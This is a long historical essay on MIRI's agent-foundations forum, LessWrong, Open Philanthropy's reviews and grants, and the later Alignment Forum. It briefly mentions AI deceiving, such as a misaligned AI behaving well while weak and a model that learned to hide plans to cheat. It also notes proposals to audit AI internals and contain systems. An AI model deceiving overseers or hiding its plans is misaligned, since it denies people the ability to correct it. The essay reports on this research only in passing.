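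Tobias Baumann thought developers would have less need of a complete theory if AI improved gradually, because they could test each system and correct their mistakes. Another commenter replied that a misaligned AI might behave well for years while it was too weak to win. A third pointed out that an AI with many rivals would risk losing to them if it waited, so it might act early and reveal its misalignment.

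On LessWrong, a commenter under *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quoted an argument that did not require settling any of this. It held that funding MIRI was a sensible way to spread the risk because its research relied on assumptions that no other group was exploring. Five years after Dewey's post, Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still called the approach one of the most controversial in the field.

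### Technical questions on a general forum

The forum was much less suited to the research itself. The technical agenda MIRI posted there in December 2014 received one comment, which praised MIRI for using less jargon than before. Readers who asked could get good explanations. In the 2016 session, for example, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen explained to one reader how logical induction had helped with self-trust.

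Dewey's thread also included a technical argument between Christiano and Dai. Christiano claimed that solving agent foundations would also solve amplification, his method of answering hard questions by dividing them among copies of a person, because both involve breaking thought into small steps and people can carry out any step simple enough for a computer chip. Dai did not see how this followed. The theory might require an agent to search for whatever best served its utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, and a person has no such formula. They left the question unresolved. Both were experienced alignment writers who had already argued at length on IAFF, while the other readers mostly discussed Dewey's probabilities and where to donate.

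## Did the narrow venues make the work more rigorous?

"Rigorous" can mean at least three things: that an author states an idea precisely enough for others to prove or refute it, that colleagues find and correct its mistakes, or that experts outside the group examine the work and accept it. Members of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) were good at the first two, which LessWrong's technical writers had already managed, but outside experts were much less impressed by the forum's work.

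### Precise statements

Slepnev wrote for both sites. When he posted Drescher's problem on LessWrong in 2011, a reader complained that he had left part of it unspecified. His 2014 forum post on logical causality, written as cousin_it, specifies its agent fully enough for anyone to work out what it will do. The agent takes the action with the best provable outcome. If two actions tie, it takes whichever comes first in a fixed order, and if it can prove nothing, it takes a default action.

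Forum posts were sometimes less exact. Slepnev left one proof in that post as "an easy exercise", and Garrabrant deliberately left terms undefined in his conjecture about proof length.

LessWrong had formal work too. Its index page *Gödelian Logic* lists a June 2012 post by Slepnev on versions of Gödel's and Löb's theorems for proofs of limited length. Two days later, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute posted a formal treatment of it. Before the forum opened, researchers had also applied provability logic, the language of Slepnev's 2014 post, to cooperating programs. Some of the improvement between 2011 and 2014 therefore came from using provability logic rather than from the change of venue.

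These threads were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show what share of posts on either site contained a theorem or received a serious correction. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because IAFF excluded non-technical philosophy. Its posts would contain more theorems than LessWrong's even if nobody had become a more careful writer.

### Mistakes found and corrected

Slepnev originally claimed that his agent could never prove a spurious counterfactual, a sentence that is true only because the agent does not take the action in question. Fallenstein found an exception. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10, prefers $10, and has the $10 first in its fixed order:

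1. The agent can prove that taking the $10 yields $10. Nothing is better, and ties go to the $10, so it can also prove that it will take the $10.
2. It can therefore prove that it will not take the $5.
3. So it can also prove the spurious counterfactual "if I take the $5, I get $10".

This does no harm, because the agent takes the $10 anyway. Fallenstein proposed a corrected claim, that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. Slepnev agreed, and the post's claim is now only that such sentences never lead to a worse result. Another member concluded that a decision theory needs to eliminate "only the malignant ones".

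Eisenstat's two refutations of the proof-length conjecture were more important corrections of the same kind. Members also reported their own failures. For example, Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* lists a post called "A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors". The index also links to a guide to shared notation, which Benson-Tilsen hosted elsewhere because the forum could not display tables.

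LessWrong's readers also found faults, as they did with Drescher's problem, but IAFF had a small group who knew the notation, read each other's proofs and could say exactly which step failed. They were less reliable on mathematics from fields none of them specialised in, as a review by outside experts showed in 2016.

### Five results under review

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether to fund MIRI and found MIRI's research unusually hard to judge. It asked MIRI for its most notable results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured results from newer staff, because a grant would pay for more people like them. This also avoided older work that might have involved Christiano, one of the reviewers.

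Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them.

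Soares, MIRI's director, forecast in advance how the external reviewers would receive the papers, and he published the forecasts with his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). The last column gives the probabilities he assigned to a good, middling or bad reception.

| Result | Subject | Reception | Forecast (good / middling / bad) |
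|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Software that helps a logical system reason about its own proofs | Technically impressive | 10% / 65% / 25% |
| *Optimal Predictors*, Kosoy's unfinished draft | The best guesses a fast program can make | Very mixed | 25% / 35% / 40% |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities that respect logical relationships | Apparently correct, but poorly motivated | 20% / 60% / 20% |
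| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Learning patterns when answers arrive late | A small result with gaps in its proof | 8% / 57% / 35% |
| Logical induction | Doing both of the above at once | No external review | None |

The paper that Soares thought had only a 10% chance of a good review did best. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer found the paper exceptionally well written, but pointed out that Fallenstein and co-author Ramana Kumar had not yet tried their method on a program that updates itself, the use they developed it for.

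Reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* accepted the theorems but questioned whether they were useful. The paper's algorithm takes "doubly exponential" time. If a problem of size n takes 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, a problem of size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 takes about 18 billion billion. The algorithm's estimates eventually settle, but one reviewer suspected that anyone who stopped it early couldn't tell how far the estimates were from their final values. This reviewer thought MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", and admitted having only skimmed their other papers.

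### A gap in a proof

*Asymptotic Convergence* drew the most serious technical criticism. An external reviewer found several problems in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depended on. One was that the proof took a bound that holds for fixed numbers and applied it to a number that itself depended on chance. For example, three dice total 17 or more only about 2% of the time, but that figure applies only if the target of 17 is chosen before the roll. If someone waits for the roll and then names whatever total came up as the target, the dice reach it every time.

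The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort, and suggested a remedy for this step. Soares, one of the paper's three authors, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". His co-author Jessica Taylor clarified two other points the reviewer had raised, and they updated the paper. Soares had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws. Taylor and the third author, Garrabrant, were also among the forum's most active researchers, so the people best placed to catch the gap had missed it.

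The outsiders made mistakes too. The same reviewer asked why the paper did not use a much simpler standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters who have been right more often. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each run of outcomes is all heads or all tails, and the runs last 10, 100 and then 1,000 rounds. If the third run is heads, a forecaster who always says "heads" has been right at least 90% of the time, so the method gives that forecaster a lot of weight, even though the chance that the next run is heads is still 50%.

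The reviewers also disagreed about how hard the paper was. One thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two.

Open Philanthropy concluded that most of the reviewed work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would do much better.

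The review covered MIRI's papers more than the forum. Only Kosoy's draft came largely from forum posts, and the review left out the theorems about updateless agents. Soares had wanted to count the two papers on logical uncertainty as one result, which would have left room for the paper on the grain of truth. He gave that paper at least a 40% chance of a good review, higher than he gave any of the others. It was also the best-known paper to come from a forum post.

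### Formal but irrelevant?

Open Philanthropy's advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

One adviser's review of *Inductive Coherence* shows that a result can be formally sound and still miss the danger. A system that never notices some pattern may be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is. But a system that satisfies the paper's definition may be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more time. The definition requires a system to be right eventually, but people need an AI to behave sensibly after a limited amount of thought.

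The adviser pointed to work on Q-learning, a common way to train AI systems by reward, as a better model of research. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers identified this fault, designed a version that corrects it, and found that the new version also performed better.

Soares agreed that such research was valuable, but thought machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI. MIRI used logic because it was the best existing tool for describing claims such as "this program outputs 7", though he did not expect advanced AI to reason by proving theorems. He argued that a practical shortcut probably won't work well if it approximates a method that would not work even in principle. The algorithm's slowness did not trouble him, because earlier theories of ideal learning could not be computed at all.

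MIRI had never claimed that its formal models were realistic. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a LessWrong post about an earlier paper on self-trust, says that the paper uses a standard kind of logic because its formal tools are convenient, even though this logic fits most real environments poorly.

Yudkowsky did not think difficult proofs were the main sign of progress either. He cited Armstrong's proposal for making an AI indifferent to whether someone uses its off-switch. The proposal failed, but it turned a joke about the danger of holding the switch into a problem researchers could work on. By this standard, a formal model is useful if it shows people an error they would otherwise make.

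This is a reasonable defence of simple models, but it does not show that MIRI had chosen the right ones. Soares traced the dispute to two other questions. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning an AI whose reasoning nobody understands in principle, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. Deep learning has since made the advisers look right about the second question. The first is still open, and more careful proofs could not have answered it.

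### Half a million dollars, with reservations

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Because of the reviews, it gave $500,000 for one year, though it thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the money partly because it thought it might have misjudged the research. Few people were clearly qualified to assess it, and Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to bring more people and more varied ideas into a neglected field. It valued MIRI's writing on the alignment problem, which went back to at least 2001, and thought its new machine learning agenda might produce better results. A small part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior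 staff had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It was concerned that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and, apart from Taylor, almost no practical experience with machine learning. Discussion on IAFF could do little to address these concerns, since most of its members already shared MIRI's approach.

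In its public reply, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. But it pointed out that the two papers on logical uncertainty had led directly to logical induction, and took this as evidence that they were steps in the right direction. Soares said that neither paper was especially compelling alone, and that the interesting part was how they related to each other. Someone reviewing one paper at a time could hardly have seen that relationship, and MIRI accepted that its explanations might have been weak.

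### One favourable review

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, sooner and on a larger scale than it had planned. It said this was largely because logical induction had received a very positive review from a machine learning researcher who had an outstanding reputation in the field and was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

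MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reports that the grant was $1.25 million a year, about half of MIRI's budget, and depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

After considering the advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research on balance. It had become more confident only that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. When Open Philanthropy later added $2,652,500 over two years, its view of the basic arguments for and against had changed little. One expert's enthusiasm is evidence that the mathematics was good, but weaker evidence that it would make AI safer.

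### What passed peer review

Soares's reference list and MIRI's review of 2016 show how far the main results had got by the end of that year.

| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| Reflective oracles | Published at a workshop on logic, rationality and interaction, 2015 |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Published at a conference on interactive theorem proving, 2015 |
| The grain of truth | Published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2016 |
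| *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong | Published at the same conference, 2016 |
| An early method for logical uncertainty, by Garrabrant and colleagues | Published at a conference on artificial general intelligence, 2016 |
| *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* | Preprints |
| Critch's theorem on cooperation between programs | Preprint |
| Logical induction | Released as a paper in 2016 |
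| Fallenstein's theorems on updateless agents | Forum posts |

Two of these published results, reflective oracles and the grain of truth, owed much to the forum's members. Both concerned game theory, and the second solved an established problem in that field, so reviewers could see why the results mattered without accepting MIRI's view of AI. Most of the forum's work on decision theory lacked this advantage. Soares thought much of MIRI's research fit awkwardly into academia, and saw this as a reason for a nonprofit to do it.

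### How much was due to the forum?

MIRI changed in several other ways while IAFF was active. Its research staff grew from three people to six during 2015, even though Soares moved into management. In 2016 it began its machine learning agenda and held six research workshops, three of them on agent foundations. It also ran a month-long series of talks and further workshops with the Future of Humanity Institute that year. Any of these changes could have improved MIRI's research, and Garrabrant's arrival probably mattered more than the choice of website, since he led the work on logical induction.

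The forum's members had also been unusually careful before they joined. Slepnev, Fallenstein and Armstrong already wrote technical posts on LessWrong and could have corrected each other there. IAFF brought them together with few distractions, which probably made corrections quicker and more frequent, but it did not bring in specialists from other fields. The gap in *Asymptotic Convergence* was discovered because Open Philanthropy commissioned a review from someone who knew the literature on online learning. The forum's system of invitations and Likes would not have brought in such a person.

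## What did the narrow venues cost in readers and newcomers?

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) had members who could find the faulty step in a proof, but it attracted few other people. A typical post seems to have drawn about two comments, and MIRI was paying most of the regular authors. The newcomers who are easiest to trace came through LessWrong or MIRI's workshops, and the forum's link system played little part. But LessWrong was losing commenters in the same years, so keeping the research there would not have given it the audience LessWrong had in 2011.

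### Seventeen days in December

MIRI counted 139 posts in 2015, or between two and three a week, but left out posts by anyone not working with MIRI. Those posts have to be counted from the forum's archive, which survives because MIRI and the LessWrong team copied everything across when the forum closed, according to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018).

The old IAFF posts are now mixed in with LessWrong's own. On GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, the December 2015 list marks an imported post only when its author has a placeholder name such as "IAFF-User-111". Anyone counting has to recognise the others by author and subject, which makes yearly totals hard to produce. That list and the one for the preceding days cover 7 to 23 December, and at least nine posts from that period appear to come from IAFF. The LessWrong column below leaves out meetup notices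 and general discussion threads.

| 7–23 December 2015 | IAFF | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 9 | 44 |
| Posts with no comments | 3 | 2 |
| Median number of comments | 2 | 13.5 |
| Most comments on one post | 15 | 313 |

This sample is small, and some of the comments may date from after the import. Much of what LessWrong's readers discussed was also not research. For example, a notice that the moderators had banned a user got 218 comments.

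Two posts from 15 December offer a closer comparison. Abram Demski posted on logical counterfactuals, apparently on IAFF, and got two comments. About half an hour later, a LessWrong user called Gram_Stone posted a prisoner's dilemma version of "agent simulates predictor", the problem Gary Drescher had sent to the private email group in 2010. Gram_Stone's post got 34 comments. LessWrong still had readers who wanted to talk about decision theory nine months after IAFF opened to the public.

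The forum did not get more active over time. GreaterWrong's list for June 2016 shows eight comments on a post by Jessica Taylor about updateless decision theory and none on a post by Stuart Armstrong about value learning. On 20 October, Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy each published a post, and GreaterWrong's list for that month shows no comments on either. Garrabrant had just produced logical induction, the result MIRI was proudest of.

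Comment counts are a poor measure of a discussion's value. Sam Eisenstat refuted the proof-length conjecture in a comment, and a comment like that is more useful to a researcher than a long thread of opinions. But an author who gets no reply cannot tell whether the post was right or wrong, or whether anyone read it.

### The same few names

Seven people wrote the nine December posts. Two of them now appear only under placeholder names, and MIRI was paying the other five. Taylor and Garrabrant were on its staff by then, while Demski, Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen were research associates, a role that MIRI had changed from mostly unpaid to paid after its summer fundraiser. So although MIRI had opened the forum to outsiders in March, it was mainly MIRI's researchers writing to each other, at least that December.

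Kirchner, Smith and colleagues came closest to a proper study of authorship in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), which covers a longer period and more than one site. They collected posts from the Alignment Forum, IAFF's successor, along with preprints of research papers. They used software to sort the articles into five groups by similarity of subject, then chose a label for each group. The last column adds up the articles by the five most prolific authors in each group. This total is an upper limit, since an article by two of the five counts twice.

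| Group | Articles | Share by the top five authors |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 45% |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 29% |
| Value alignment | 670 | 25% |
| AI governance | 383 | 18% |
| Tool alignment | 593 | 13% |

The first group is closest to IAFF's subject. Its three most prolific authors, Armstrong, Garrabrant and Demski, were all IAFF regulars, and Armstrong wrote 154 of the articles.

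The forum's restricted access can't easily be blamed for this concentration, because the figures run to 2022, four years after the forum shut. Work on foundations also appeared mostly as forum posts, while applied work appeared mostly as preprints, and a person can write several posts in the time it takes a team to finish a paper. Some of the concentration probably comes from the subject itself, which needs an unusual mixture of logic, game theory and patience with undefined problems. The study's yearly totals are also not much help with IAFF. Kirchner and colleagues found fewer than 20 articles a year around 2017, which is hard to reconcile with MIRI's count of 139 for 2015 and suggests that they missed much of the old forum or dated its posts differently.

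### How people got in

Kosoy's route is the best documented. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she describes taking a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then working in software, mostly on computer vision, instead of going into academia. She came across papers by Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber on general AI by chance and liked the mathematics. Further reading led her to LessWrong, where other people were discussing the same things. She began posting her own ideas there, was invited to workshops, and eventually MIRI offered to pay her, which let her spend less time on other work.

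Kosoy started with no academic post and apparently no contacts in the field. On LessWrong she could publish without anyone's permission, among people who could judge the result. She later wrote much of her work on optimal estimators as posts on IAFF. That forum was useful to her as a researcher, but she had first become one MIRI could notice by posting on LessWrong.

Armstrong had also written technical posts on LessWrong years before he became a paid associate, and Vladimir Slepnev had been one of the site's main writers on decision theory before he pushed for a separate forum. So a good part of IAFF's membership came from LessWrong.

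Examples of people who used the link system are harder to find. GreaterWrong's list for mid-October 2015 includes a link that Tom Everitt submitted, probably through IAFF, to a paper extending the two standard decision theories to sequences of choices. The link got no comments. Everitt did join the discussion soon afterwards. In its review of 2015, MIRI wrote that it was more hopeful about corrigibility after discussions at its 2016 colloquium series, and it named his work on stopping AI systems from seizing their own reward signal among several reasons. But there is no sign that the link contributed to this.

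On 17 December 2015, IAFF-User-111 posted two documents connecting updateless decision theory with reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. One got five comments and the other got none. Five was a high number for the forum that month, so members sometimes took unfamiliar contributions seriously.

These are only the outsiders whose submissions became visible. A newcomer's link stayed hidden until two members had clicked "Like", so someone who submitted a good post, heard nothing and gave up probably left no trace in the public archive. Without the forum's records of hidden submissions, nobody can say how many such people there were.

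### The workshop route

Garrabrant got in faster than Kosoy. Before joining MIRI, he earned a doctorate in mathematics at UCLA, in combinatorics, according to *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021). He joined the staff seven months after the workshop where he proposed his conjecture about proof length. In between, he worked for MIRI as a research associate and posted drafts on the forum. One of them, on logical uncertainty, drew two comments, according to GreaterWrong's list for October 2015.

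MIRI held six workshops that summer and sponsored a three-week Summer Fellows programme. It credits these events directly with two job offers, one to Garrabrant and one to Mihály Bárász, who planned to join later. In 2013 MIRI had expected a workshop to cost about $5,000. If that estimate still held, the six workshops would have cost around $30,000, which was very cheap for recruiting Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction.

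A workshop has advantages over a comment thread for training someone. A participant who does not understand why a result matters can ask and get an answer within a minute. MIRI also learns more from seeing how a person thinks when an idea fails than from reading a polished post. On the forum, newcomers had to work out the motivation for themselves, because Fallenstein had set it up partly so that members could skip explaining it.

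But a workshop can only train people who have heard of it and have time to attend. Kosoy went to workshops too, but only after LessWrong, and a workshop could not have filled the open site's earlier role. MIRI seems to have partly understood this, because in 2015 it also sponsored 36 MIRIx events, local meetings for people interested in its research. One of these, about the Sleeping Beauty probability puzzle, appears in the December list as a notice on LessWrong.

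Much of the evidence for the workshops also comes from their successes. MIRI reported the two offers but not how many participants did nothing further. A fair comparison would need the number of people who went through each route and how many of them were still doing research some years later.

### A volunteer the forum lost

People who worked on machine learning would have been the most useful of those the forum might have put off, because MIRI had so little practical experience in the field.

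In March 2015, in the comments on *New forum for MIRI research*, the reader who objected most angrily to the ban on recent AI research also seems to have offered a research programme. This reader thought MIRI should stop trying to design a safe agent and look for ways to use very capable AI that could not act by itself. People would audit the AI's internal processes as it ran to detect deception. MIRI would devise traps and tests to measure how dangerous a system was, develop containment procedures, and study which social skills a system would have to lack to be unable to manipulate its operators.

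A commenter who worked for MIRI replied that the proposal was probably useful and that Armstrong was already working on some of the same problems on the forum. The proposal was therefore on topic, but its author had already refused to take part because of how the rules described the topic.

Another reader argued that the plan would not work, because a useful superintelligent tool would have to search for solutions and plan how to reach them, and it could return a disastrous plan that people carried out without realising the danger. The reader thought the danger came from the power of the search, whatever the system was called. This is a good objection to relying on tools alone, and companies went on to build agents anyway, but the audits and tests are just as useful for agents. OpenAI's 2025 study of a model that learned to hide its plans to cheat was roughly this kind of research. Hardly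 anyone was doing it in 2015, and IAFF could have been an early place to discuss it.

One angry comment cannot show how many machine learning researchers stayed away. Patrick LaVictoire softened the rule during the discussion, but the people most likely to have been put off would have read the first version and left without commenting. Some of them would not have joined a forum about logic and self-reference whatever its rules.

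### What LessWrong still had to offer

LessWrong's steep fall in activity came after IAFF had opened, which does not fit very well with the usual defence of the move, that LessWrong was dying anyway. *Data Analysis of LW*, written by a member of the team that relaunched the site, reports that most measures of activity peaked around 2011 and then held steady or fell slowly until 2015. It calls the steep fall that followed "The Great Decline of 2015-2017". Its charts show no new commenters at all in the months before the relaunch.

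The combined departure of several groups explains LessWrong's decline more plausibly than the loss of the technical writers alone. Each group that left for its own site gave the remaining readers one less reason to visit. The technical writers numbered only a dozen or so and had never drawn much of the traffic, so their departure may have contributed a little but could hardly have caused a decline on that scale.

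LessWrong was also still large compared with the alternatives. A commenter on *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* points out that, despite the talk of decline, its pageviews had stayed five to ten times higher than the EA Forum's. In the relaunch team's data, logged-out views outnumbered logged-in views by more than ten to one. A technical post there would have reached many people who never commented, and one of them might have become a contributor like Kosoy.

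IAFF's pages were public too, and it had a feed for following new posts, but people had to know the forum existed before they could subscribe. Someone who came to LessWrong for an essay on procrastination could run into a post about Löb's theorem, whereas IAFF didn't attract readers through unrelated topics. One of the organisers offered a partial remedy at the launch, telling a worried reader that they hoped to write LessWrong posts about the forum's more digestible work. The LessWrong team later drew a similar contrast in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, crediting the accessible discussions on LessWrong with bringing newcomers into the research.

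LessWrong's relaunch brought back posts, votes and new accounts, but comments stayed far below their old level even after the technical work returned. This is a reason not to overestimate the loss from the narrow venues. In November 2018, under *History of LessWrong some data graphics*, a set of charts by the user Said, one commenter remembered days with so many hundreds of comments that keeping up meant writing a program to collect them. The commenter found it strange that posts on AI alignment now got so few replies compared with the old decision theory posts, although many more people must be working on the subject. Another participant replied that people's habits on the site had changed.

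If MIRI had stayed on LessWrong in 2015, its mathematics would probably not have drawn the long threads of 2011. It might still have drawn a few more readers like the one who stayed for Slepnev's decision theory posts without being able to follow all of the mathematics. MIRI had only six research staff at the end of 2015, so even one or two more researchers would have been a large gain for the field.

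## What replaced these venues, and what happened to their contents?

In 2018 the team that had relaunched LessWrong opened the Alignment Forum to replace the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF). Only members could post there directly, but everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply. The team hoped this would let researchers talk with other experts without cutting them off from newcomers. LessWrong later imported Arbital's articles too.

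### One discussion on two sites

The LessWrong team spent several months talking to the people who ran IAFF before opening a test version of the new forum in July 2018. The team thought IAFF was difficult to maintain and made it hard to bring in new researchers. IAFF was also built around agent foundations, and the team wanted researchers with other approaches to join the same conversation.

Suppose a student with no contacts in the field wants to join in. The new system works like this:

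1. A member publishes a post on the Alignment Forum, and the software copies it to LessWrong.
2. The student comments on the LessWrong copy. Everyone on LessWrong can read the comment and answer it, but it does not appear on the Alignment Forum.
3. A member who finds the comment useful promotes it to the Alignment Forum. In the test version only administrators could do this.
4. Members can now vote on the comment there. The student earns karma on the Alignment Forum, separate from any earned on LessWrong, and can use it to vote on other people's work.
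5. If members often promote the student's writing and vote for it, the software recommends the student to the moderators as a possible member.

Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, described the last step on MIRI's blog on launch day. The second step is the main improvement over IAFF, because the student's comment is public from the start and can get an answer within minutes, even if no member promotes it.

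LessWrong now had something close to the technical section that its readers had proposed in 2011 and 2014, and the section had its own web address. One reader rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialist sections but hated the "explicit status stratification". LessWrong now showed an omega symbol beside scores from the Alignment Forum, and the reader asked the team to "at least hide our lack of worth from us".

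### What the first members expected

The forum started with 50 to 100 members from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, universities and elsewhere. Before launch, 34 of the people invited to the test version answered a survey about what they wanted to read, using a scale where 4 meant a post every week or two and 5 meant a third of everything they saw.

| Type of post | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Theory of the kind MIRI produced | 4.4 |
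| Machine learning research on safety | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Summaries of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Forecasts of when general AI will arrive | 2.2 |

The respondents wanted machine learning and informal argument almost as much as theory, though IAFF's rules had discouraged much of both. Only one expected the link with LessWrong to make them contribute less, but people who disliked LessWrong may have been less likely to answer.

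Together the 34 predicted that they would write about one post and three comments a day. By August 2021, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day since the launch. This rate can't be compared directly with the prediction, because many more than 34 people were writing and the totals may include imported posts. But the forum was clearly busier than IAFF, whose members had published two or three posts a week in 2015.

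### Who could become a member

The forum still had only 50 to 100 members in August 2021, so most of its several hundred contributors must have contributed without full membership. This is the best evidence that promotion from LessWrong worked. But nobody seems to have counted how many of these people were new to the field, and some were probably established researchers who had never become members.

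Membership was much harder to get. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator recalls approving three or four people from a pile of old applications, shortly before a day when participants in MIRI's summer programme were due to write posts. The moderator expected people to get in by having comments promoted, doing alignment work that the moderator knew and thought good, or attending a suitable event. Personal contact therefore still helped, as it had when MIRI recruited through workshops.

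In 2021 an academic who had applied three times for membership without success complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The academic had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to join the forum. The academic and Owen Shen had written a long review of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The review appeared on the forum, but because of a software bug only its first author could reply to comments.

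Habryka apologised and explained the policy. Nearly all the researchers he had consulted before the launch said they would not use an open forum, because such forums were so poor. Members could also promote other people's work, so he thought of them as more like a journal's editors than its authors. The team had considered the academic for membership and decided against it, but Habryka admitted that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability.

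This gap was awkward for a forum meant to bring different approaches together. Three leading machine learning conferences accepted 2,328 AI safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026, according to an automated classification. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers.

The academic also objected to having to go through LessWrong at all, and predicted that other researchers would react badly to hearing that they could join a safety forum only by posting on a rationality forum and hoping someone noticed. For the same reason, the academic had not wanted the review to appear only on LessWrong. In 2014 LessWrong's readers had mostly been guessing what outsiders thought of their site. This firsthand account from one outsider suggests that MIRI's concern about reputation had some basis.

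Habryka accepted that the association carried a risk but thought it was worth taking. Many of the researchers he most wanted already checked LessWrong often, and it is hard to get people to visit several sites. He said earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular participants, and thought the Alignment Forum would have failed too without its link to LessWrong. He was defending a system he had designed, but IAFF's empty comment threads are consistent with his explanation.

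The complaint led the Alignment Forum to let non-members submit work on the site itself from August 2021. Each submission appeared on LessWrong immediately, and an administrator decided within three days whether to accept it to the Forum, giving at least a sentence of explanation for a rejection. Habryka had first said that giving feedback on everything would take two or three full-time staff.

The forum also recommended a list of introductory series of posts to newcomers. One reader who became interested in alignment in late 2021 followed the list literally and began with MIRI's series on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The reader found it a confusing place to start but came to appreciate it later. Another reader pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, and the site's staff agreed that the list was out of date.

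### Moving the old forums

The LessWrong team and MIRI imported all of IAFF's posts in 2018, redirected the old web addresses to the new copies, and emailed former contributors about the import. Readers can still follow an old proof and the corrections below it, but they can't always tell who wrote them. Some old posts have placeholder names, which may belong to people who never claimed their accounts.

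Mathematicians found the new site's editor frustrating at first. One user of the test version found that copied formulas stayed linked, so editing one silently changed the other. On IAFF, the same user could write in an ordinary mathematics editor and paste in the result. The LessWrong team later added a plain-text option.

The EA Forum also moved that autumn. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had taken it over from its volunteers the year before, and the old software was nearing the end of its life. *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* describes CEA's plan to rebuild the site on LessWrong's new code, carry over the posts, accounts and karma, and redirect old links. The new version opened in November 2018. *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched* says that LessWrong's developers helped fix its bugs and hoped to learn from CEA's changes.

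That arrangement is now ending. Etherington (2026), in *EA Forum Update*, explained that the shared code had become slow to change and expensive to run, and that CEA had less than one full-time engineer for the forum. CEA had already replaced the pages that get about 80% of the traffic and expected the rest to take another 12 to 18 months. In August 2026 a user reported that the button for copying a post to LessWrong had stopped working.

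### Arbital's articles find readers

By early 2025 nobody could register or log in on Arbital, and its pages loaded slowly or not at all. That February the LessWrong team, again working with MIRI, moved the public articles to LessWrong, including about 250,000 words by Yudkowsky. The team also rebuilt several of Arbital's features, as *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains.

| Feature | What it does | On LessWrong |
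|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Show other versions of a page as tabs | Users can add new ones |
| Likes | Show which readers recommend a page | Also decide the order of pages in the index |
| Summaries | Appear when a reader hovers over a link | Users can write their own |
| Red links | Mark ideas that nobody has explained yet | Users can add them |
| Claims | Let readers give a probability for a statement | Users can create them |
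| Reading paths and requisites | Choose pages to suit what a reader knows | Only on imported pages |

Nobody can build new reading paths, although Arbital's team had put a great deal of work into them. Lenses survived, partly because a member of the LessWrong team valued them as a way to avoid fights between authors. Arbital had mainly wanted them for different kinds of reader. On LessWrong, someone who thinks they could write a much better page can add their own version as a lens, and the version with the most likes comes first. On Wikipedia, they would have to replace another person's work, and that person would often try to undo the change. Lenses on LessWrong also give writers more individual credit, which Arbital had never managed to do.

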